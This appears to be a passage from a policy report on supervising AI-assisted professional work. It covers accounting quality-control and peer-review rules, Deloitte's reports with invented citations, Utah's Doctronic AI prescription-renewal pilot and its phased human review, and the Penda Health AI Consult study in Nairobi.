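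One person can hold several of the roles QC 1000 creates, including responsibility for running the system and for monitoring it. The September amendments also let firms give certain roles to outsiders, which could help a sole practitioner willing to pay an outsider.

SQMS 1 acknowledges that its requirements on direction, supervision and review "may not be relevant" to a sole practitioner. It lets people inspect their own finished work, but warns that this carries a higher risk that nobody will detect or report a breach. It suggests letting some time pass before the inspection, and hiring an outsider if the results show that self-inspection isn't working. But a practitioner who keeps missing the same error won't get those results until someone else finds it.

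The Journal of Accountancy's *How to monitor a firm's system of quality management*, written by an AICPA manager, gives the example of a sole practitioner with five clients, who may find it easier to check everything than to design a sample. That is more thorough than a large firm could manage, but the practitioner is still checking their own work. Similarly, under *QC Section 30*, one of the PCAOB's older rules, the person responsible for an audit can reread the file after issuing the report and count that as monitoring, if the firm is small and has few qualified managers.

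### Outside review every three years

In peer review, an accountant from another firm examines a practice's work, usually once every three years. According to the AICPA (2025), members in public practice who issue reports under its standards must belong to a firm enrolled in peer review, and many states require peer review for a licence. Firms that perform audits get a system review, in which the reviewer interviews staff, looks at training records and tests a cross-section of the work, concentrating on the riskiest jobs. Firms that do only simpler work, such as compilations (financial statements an accountant prepares from a client's figures without verifying them), can have a lighter review of selected reports.

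Many of these firms have only one professional. VSCPA, Virginia's society of accountants, counted 378 enrolled firms, of which 120 had a single professional. Regular outside review is therefore practical for at least some people who work alone, though almost no solo lawyer has to undergo it.

The AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) covers about 19,600 reviews accepted from 2022 to 2024. Of the system reviews, 82 percent ended in a pass, 12 percent in a pass with deficiencies and 6 percent in a fail. Of the individual audits that reviewers examined in 2024, 18 percent departed materially from professional standards, down from 23 percent in 2022. The rate for all audits could be lower, because reviewers look for risky ones. An audit that departed from the standards may also still have reached the right conclusion.

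The largest firms seem to do better in PCAOB inspections. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that inspectors found significant deficiencies in six of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed in 2025. The two programmes choose audits differently and apply different tests, so the comparison doesn't show that PwC's audits are twice as good as a small firm's. The totals also don't separate errors involving AI from other errors.

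A review every three years can also miss a lot. If a sole practitioner issues 30 reports a year and the peer reviewer reads three from a single year, each of the 90 reports in the cycle has a one-in-30 chance of being selected. The reviewer would probably notice if the practitioner had used the same faulty AI prompt for every report, but would be unlikely to catch a single invented figure. Clients would also have been using the reports for months by the time of the review.

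### Who should choose the reviewer

The most contested issue in QC 1000 was whether an outsider can be independent of the firm that pays for the review. The 2024 version required firms that audit more than 100 listed companies to appoint at least one independent person to evaluate their main judgements about their own quality systems. The September amendments removed this requirement. Ho describes the arguments in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*.

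In July, investors' representatives argued that a quality system needs some independent challenge, and that the PCAOB had overstated the cost by comparing this narrow role with a seat on a large company's board. When the PCAOB adopted the amendments in September, its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the outsider and could remove them, so the outsider might prefer to protect the relationship. George Botic, a PCAOB member, voted for the amendments but was disappointed that they removed the role completely. The PCAOB had considered keeping it for the five firms that audit more than 500 listed companies, and he doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for them.

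Logothetis's objection is sound, but it is a better argument for changing who appoints the reviewer than for having no reviewer. It also applies to the outside reviewer a sole practitioner hires under AS 1220, and to peer reviewers, whom firms generally choose and pay themselves.

As a partial remedy, a committee has to accept each peer review, and AICPA observers sit in on some committee meetings. In 2024 the observers examined 199 reviews in advance, and their comments led committees to delay or defer acceptance of 19, almost one in ten, even though qualified accountants had done the reviews. The observers select reviews partly for risk, so the share for all reviews is probably lower. A bar that wanted solo lawyers to buy outside review could add a similar check on the reviews or assign the reviewers itself.

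| Rule | Work covered | Sole practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| AS 1201 | Audits of listed companies and brokers | Supervises any helpers, with nobody above |
| AS 1220 | The same audits, plus reviews of interim accounts | Must find an outside reviewer |
| QC 1000 (from 15 December 2026) | Work under PCAOB standards | Can hold several or all of the roles |
| SQMS 1 | Private-company audits, reviews and compilations | Can inspect their own work |
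| ISQM 1 | Audits, reviews and related services under international standards | Counts as a firm |
| AICPA peer review | Mostly private-company reports | Has an outside review every three years |

### Tax returns and the people who prepare them

Peer reviewers don't examine tax or management advice unless it affects financial statements, as when a company's accounts include an estimate of the tax it owes. SQMS 1 also excludes such work, along with ordinary bookkeeping. For someone who is the only reviewer of tax returns, AICPA & CIMA's *5 tips for QM success* sensibly recommends documenting the review process and keeping a log of issues resolved, though neither step provides a second reviewer.

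Treasury Circular 230 governs lawyers, certified public accountants and others who represent clients before the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its supervisory duty, in section 10.36, requires whoever has principal authority over a firm's federal tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures for complying with the circular. If the firm names nobody, the IRS can identify the responsible person. This avoids the problem of shared responsibility that Schneyer described.

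The duty is much weaker against a single AI error. The IRS can discipline the person in charge only if people at the firm have engaged in a pattern or practice of violations and that person failed to act through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence. One return with an invented deduction would not be enough. A practitioner with no staff also has nobody for the procedures to cover, much as with Rule 5.1.

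Under section 10.22 of the circular, practitioners are presumed to have been diligent if they rely on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, training, supervising and evaluating that person. Software is not a person, so someone who copies an AI model's answer into a return probably can't use the presumption. That seems right, because the practitioner must then show that they checked the answer.

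Many paid preparers are outside this system. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS had no authority to impose testing and training requirements on people who only prepare returns. They must still register for an identification number and sign the returns they prepare for pay, and they can face penalties for taking unreasonable positions. A few states, including California and Oregon, add their own requirements. Elsewhere, someone with no qualifications can use AI to prepare hundreds of returns a season without a firm, a peer reviewer or any duty to have procedures.

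### Deloitte's two reports

These rules don't cover consulting either, even when an accounting firm does it. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on the system that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book to a colleague of his who had never written it. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version appeared in October, with 127 references instead of 141 and a disclosure that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

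In November 2025 the *Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan by Deloitte cited at least four research papers that did not exist. The province had paid almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report.

Both reports were advisory work, so audit review rules didn't apply. An audit partner at the same firm would have needed a documented review of the file and, for a listed company, a second reviewer's approval. No audit inspector or peer reviewer would have read the reports later, either. Deloitte may well have reviewed both drafts internally, but the public record doesn't show who checked the references or how. Audit-style review might not have helped, since a reviewer who concentrates on major judgements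 may not check the footnotes.

The cases show that a person can have many colleagues without any of them looking up a reference. Outsiders found the errors because governments published the reports. Most consulting reports stay with the client, who may be no more able than a solo lawyer's client to spot an invented source.

A refund is a weak substitute for supervision because someone has to find the error and the client has to be important enough to insist on repayment. It also returns only part of the fee, and the loss could have been far larger if a government had hired the wrong number of nurses because of a false citation. Liability insurance might cover such a loss, but insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to the type of policy that accountants buy.

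### How firms monitor their AI tools

Audit rules require firms to monitor their technology. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including AI. The firms had processes for testing and certifying a tool before use. But once a tool was in use, they mostly tracked how often staff used it and generally did not measure its effect on audit quality.

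A usage count could be misleading. If 90 percent of teams use a tool, the tool may be helpful, or staff may have stopped doing the work themselves. A firm could learn more by having people redo a sample of the tool's work without seeing its answers, then comparing the error rates.

Published findings that a particular audit failed because of AI seem to be rare so far. Inspectors usually look at the previous year's audits, so the effects of newer tools will take time to appear in their reports. In a disciplinary case reported in February 2026, KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal training test about using AI. The firm caught the cheating itself, which counts in favour of its monitoring. But the cheating also means that a completed course is poor evidence that someone knows how to check AI output, and courts have sometimes spared law firms partly because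 their lawyers had completed one.

### Faster books and unsure software

The best evidence on everyday accounting comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. The paper combines a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized companies that used AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week and shifted about 8.5 percent of their time from routine data entry to other work, such as talking to clients and checking quality. Companies that used the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were about 12 percent more detailed.

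The software attached a confidence score to its suggestions, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Less experienced accountants were more likely to accept the suggestion, as research on automation bias would predict. This gives some support to having a senior person review the work. It also suggests that a small practice could use a cheaper safeguard, a required manual check of every entry below a set score.

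These results are less informative about accuracy. Accountants who adopt AI may already be more efficient or have simpler clients, so the software may not have caused the whole difference. A detailed ledger can still have an expense in the wrong category. A confidence score helps only with errors that the model scores low, and invented references often come with no sign of uncertainty.

The gain in clients also poses a risk for people who work alone. An accountant who serves 55 percent more clients in the same hours has about a third less time for each. That may still leave plenty of time for checking if AI does the data entry well, but an accountant who fills the time saved with new clients sends out more work with no more checking than before.

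### Who signs when a platform does the work

With do-it-yourself tax software, the customer signs the return and is responsible for it, even if an AI assistant suggested a deduction. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, also sells a service in which a tax expert prepares and signs the return. Who signs matters more than how much AI the product uses, because a paid preparer who signs can face penalties and so has a reason to check the return. Intuit's calculation guarantee covers penalties and interest caused by a calculation error, but it may not help a customer who gave the right figures and followed bad advice about which deduction to claim.

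Bookkeeping platforms usually have no signer, because monthly books don't need a signature and bookkeepers don't need a licence. Bench, which used software and human bookkeepers to keep the books of thousands of small American businesses, shut down without warning on 27 December 2024, days before many clients' financial year ended. Another company bought it within days and restored the service. No professional regulator was responsible for making sure customers could get their records back.

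No outsider has to examine those books unless a lender or an auditor asks for them. A small business that never borrows much or needs an audit might rely on them for years before anyone outside the platform, perhaps a tax inspector, looks at them.

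## Medicine: AI prescribing, telehealth and hospital oversight

Unlike a bookkeeping platform, which can hire anyone it likes to keep a client's books, a hospital must check a doctor's record before letting them treat patients there, and it has reasons to keep monitoring them afterwards. But many doctors work outside hospitals, and telehealth companies, which treat patients by video, phone or chat, may not be affiliated with a hospital.

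### What a hospital adds

US hospitals credential doctors and conduct peer review. Federal law also requires them to search the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when a doctor applies and every two years after that. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to keep reviewing data on each doctor's performance.

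A hospital that does this badly can be liable for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, because a jury could find that its nurses had not watched the leg closely enough and that it should have required a consultation. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court made the duty more explicit, holding that a hospital must choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls, and enforce adequate rules for patient care. Many other states accept some version of this duty. An injured patient can sue over a breach of it, whereas New York's rules for law firms depended on a regulator deciding to act.

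State law adds rules for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. More than half the states let experienced nurse practitioners work without a doctor. The others require an agreement with a doctor, and physician assistants usually need a supervising or collaborating doctor. Texas is fairly strict. Outside hospitals and underserved areas, a doctor there can delegate prescribing to at most seven full-time staff, or the equivalent in part-time staff, and must review some of their charts and meet with them regularly.

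| Check | Hospital | Solo clinic | Telehealth platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentialing | Compulsory | Only by health insurers, if the doctor joins their networks | Up to the company, unless it bills health insurers |
| Peer review | Committees of doctors | None, unless the doctor arranges it | Up to the company |
| Liability for poor oversight | Established in many states | Covers the owner's own care and staff | Possible, but less tested |
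| Supervision of nurses and assistants | State law and hospital rules | State law | State law, often at a distance |

None of the rules on nurses and assistants was written for software. They assume that the supervised person has a licence to lose, and a cap like the one in Texas limits how much work one doctor can answer for. Seven nurse practitioners who each see 20 patients a day produce 140 visits, while an AI system has no such limit on the number of visits it can handle.

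### A telehealth company that automated refills without AI

Done Global, a California company, sold subscriptions for the treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute Adderall and other stimulants illegally. According to the US Justice Department, the company arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million. It kept first appointments short and discouraged follow-up by refusing to pay clinicians for it. An "auto-refill" feature sent a monthly request for more pills on the patient's behalf.

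Licensed clinicians, many of them subject to state supervision rules, signed those prescriptions. The company could still weaken this check because it set the length of appointments and decided what it paid clinicians for. No hospital committee could object, and subscribers who wanted the pills had little reason to complain. Done shows that a licensed clinician's name on a prescription may mean very little, but it is an extreme case involving addictive drugs and can't show how typical telehealth companies behave.

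### How Doctronic renews a prescription

In January 2026 Utah began to let AI renew prescriptions. Doctronic, a start-up that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, runs the service for Utah residents. State law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals, so the company got a waiver through a state sandbox similar to the one for legal services. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract. It dates from October 2025 and runs for 12 months.

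The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes harder cases to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

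The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin E to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, the office described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with the rest of the memorandum, which gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter and proposes requiring current laboratory results for some of the blood thinners. The list also includes the painkiller ketorolac, but doesn't distinguish the tablets, which US labelling limits to five days of use, from the eye drops. The software or a doctor would therefore have to catch a mistaken 30-day renewal of the tablets.

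### When the doctors stop checking

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10 percent a month | Afterwards |

Doctors therefore never stop checking entirely, but after phase 1 a patient could take the wrong drug before anyone reviews the prescription. The contract requires a review of every case in phase 2, but Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company would sample only 10 percent.

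The office has since tightened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups match the nine classes on the original list, doctors will have reviewed at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. This improves on the old rule, under which a run of easy blood pressure renewals could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

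Even so, samples of this size are better for finding common errors than rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, a batch of 250 has only a 22 percent chance of containing at least one such case, and 1,250 renewals have a 71 percent chance. The doctor would also have to recognise the case for the review to catch it.

The contract also requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, among other measures, but sets no minimum rate. The state was stricter in its second agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. In a comparison of the two pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that doctors must agree with Legion's system more than 98 percent of the time on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000.

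### What the first five months showed

Doctronic must report monthly on the renewals its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, complaints, and any harm it learns about. About three months into the pilot, the office said on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients.

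The results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors thought 31 percent of those referrals were overly cautious. The office welcomed the caution and wrote in its data sheet that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

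When the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors was satisfied.

The 97 percent figure is too favorable because the second doctors reviewed only the nine of every 100 recommendations that a colleague had questioned. Their opinions could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the other 91 and questioned one in twenty, four or five more renewals would have been in dispute. The 91 percent figure is fairer. It is well below the 98 percent that Legion has to reach, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreement differently.

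The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have struggled to notice if it had failed to ask a question it should have. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review, which will be more useful if those reviewers talk to some of the patients themselves. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, objected that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors doesn't by itself prove the tool is safe to use alone.

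Harm could also easily go unreported. The October 2025 contract doesn't require Doctronic to tell the original prescribing doctor about a renewal. If the patient later comes in with kidney damage, that doctor may not know that AI renewed the prescription, and Doctronic may never hear about the damage.

### The missing medical record

A Surescripts record can show that a patient collected a drug every month, but not that a blood test has since revealed kidney disease or that a hospital told the patient to stop taking it. Critics therefore wanted Doctronic to obtain the patient's full medical record before renewing any prescription.

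The office answered in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals often happen without one. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing history alone, and busy clinics approve queues of refill requests with limited review. A strict requirement would also shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it record the reason if a patient refuses.

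This is a fair argument about access and against comparing AI with an ideal doctor. But an emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, and is meant to be temporary. The pilot covers long-term treatment, where the office conceded that changes in a patient's health matter most. For riskier drugs, the office proposed something closer to what the critics wanted. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor at around day 90. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, have since come off the list.

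### Who answers for a bad renewal

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal. The office says in its FAQ that this puts an accountable practitioner behind each order and leaves professional licensing standards unchanged. But in the October 2025 contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient.

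Akber Datoo worried about solicitors who merely absorb the blame for software. A named prescriber in Utah may not even face professional discipline for an AI system's errors. The waiver does not stop patients from suing, but it gives the doctor less reason to ask how the system reached its decisions.

The contract preserves patients' legal remedies and contains no insurance clause. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. Yet its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap.

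The office now requires every company in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure itself, before enrolling a patient. Explicit cover matters because some ordinary policies exclude AI. Applicants must also submit the policy before signing, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Self-insurance is weaker, since the FAQ mentions no minimum amount and a start-up that has run out of money can't pay a claim.

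In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised the problem of unclear accountability. She said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the drugs in the experiment low-risk and worries more about later expansion, when officials may look less closely.

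### The medical board's objection

In its proposal, which forms part of the contract, Doctronic promised to share its results with the state's medical board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

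The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told ABC News that the message was essentially "no, you don't have a say in it" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

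The state had the better argument for continuing with phase 1, when a doctor reads everything. But the board had a stronger case on consultation, because a licensing board sees which prescribing mistakes lead to complaints and the state could easily have asked it. The office has since set up a working group with the board and presents new proposals to it.

### Other pilots and other states

Utah has moved quickly, and its FAQ now covers a third renewal service, August AI, and two companies whose software does more than renew prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The system can move past this stage only if doctors agree with it at least 95 percent of the time and it never misses a condition that should have stopped it. Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. The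 double review makes sense because starting treatment is riskier than continuing it, but Utah now has three different approaches to the pass mark.

Like Utah, Texas and Wyoming waive rules for AI companies, and Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, lists Arizona and Delaware among the states with sandboxes. Doctronic has talked to officials in Arizona and Wyoming, but as of July 2026 no other state seems to have started a prescribing pilot like Utah's.

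The federal position is unsettled. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine and wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

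### Penda's checker in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, used AI to check clinicians' decisions, whereas in Utah a doctor checks the AI's. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors and often see patients with no senior colleague in the room. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study of the tool, called AI Consult, provides the best evidence so far that AI can supply a second check where clinicians have little supervision.

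AI Consult runs inside the clinic's record system and reads the notes as the clinician enters them. It responds at set points, such as after the clinician records a diagnosis or a treatment. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red for a warning that the clinician must view before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision. Clinicians commit to a view before seeing the AI's, which probably reduces the automation bias that lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan who received faulty suggestions.

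The researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Penda estimated that using it everywhere would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

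Those are large gains for a cheap check, but most errors remain. The annual estimates amount to about one diagnostic error prevented for every 18 visits. Combined with a 16 percent fall, that implies diagnostic errors in roughly 35 percent of visits without the tool and 29 percent with it.

To get clinicians to use the warnings, Penda had colleagues promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell from 35–40 percent to about 20 percent. A solo practitioner using a similar program would have nobody else to notice ignored warnings.

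The study found no clear benefit to patients' health. When staff followed up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect with that measure. A trial that followed patients with serious conditions for longer would be more likely to detect one.

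The raters who determined the error rates read notes and didn't examine patients, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their work look better than it was. Because the researchers assigned clinicians, not patients, to the two groups, a few unusually good clinicians could also affect the result more than the number of visits suggests.

OpenAI had a direct interest in the outcome because its GPT-4o model powered AI Consult and its researchers wrote the study with Penda's. The random assignment and outside raters limit how far that interest could have skewed the findings, but an independent team should repeat the study, perhaps with a newer model, which might catch more mistakes. A clinic in a rich country might gain less if its clinicians make fewer mistakes to begin with.

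### What regulators ask of doctors, hospitals and therapists

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Under the policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI remains responsible for the care and accountable for harm. This fits a doctor who reads an AI suggestion and then treats a patient, but it fits Utah's named prescriber poorly, because the prescriber may never see the patient and the state has promised not to enforce some of the conduct rules.

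In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance for healthcare organisations. They recommend that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, tell patients about it where appropriate, protect their data, assess tools for risk and bias, train staff, monitor how the tools perform over time, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. A large hospital can assign most of this work to existing committees. A solo doctor could follow the advice on monitoring by rereading a sample of AI-written notes each month, but would be overseeing their own work.

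An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 prohibits AI from conducting therapy, making independent therapeutic decisions or writing treatment plans that a licensed professional hasn't reviewed and approved. Therapists can still use it for administrative work. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban applies to platforms as well as licensed therapists, which closes a gap in supervision rules. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot that a lonely person treats as a therapist, and it doesn't help people who can't find a human therapist.

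Changes in 2026 have mostly concerned disclosure and licensing. Since 1 January, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. Disclosure lets a patient ask for a doctor, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the AI's decision.

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have gone further, with bills to license AI medical services. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that these efforts would require audits of systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train and sit exams for years before they can practise alone. A common exam would at least replace pass marks that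 vary from one Utah contract to the next. But unlike a doctor, an AI model can be replaced overnight after passing, so the state would have to retest the system after every significant update.
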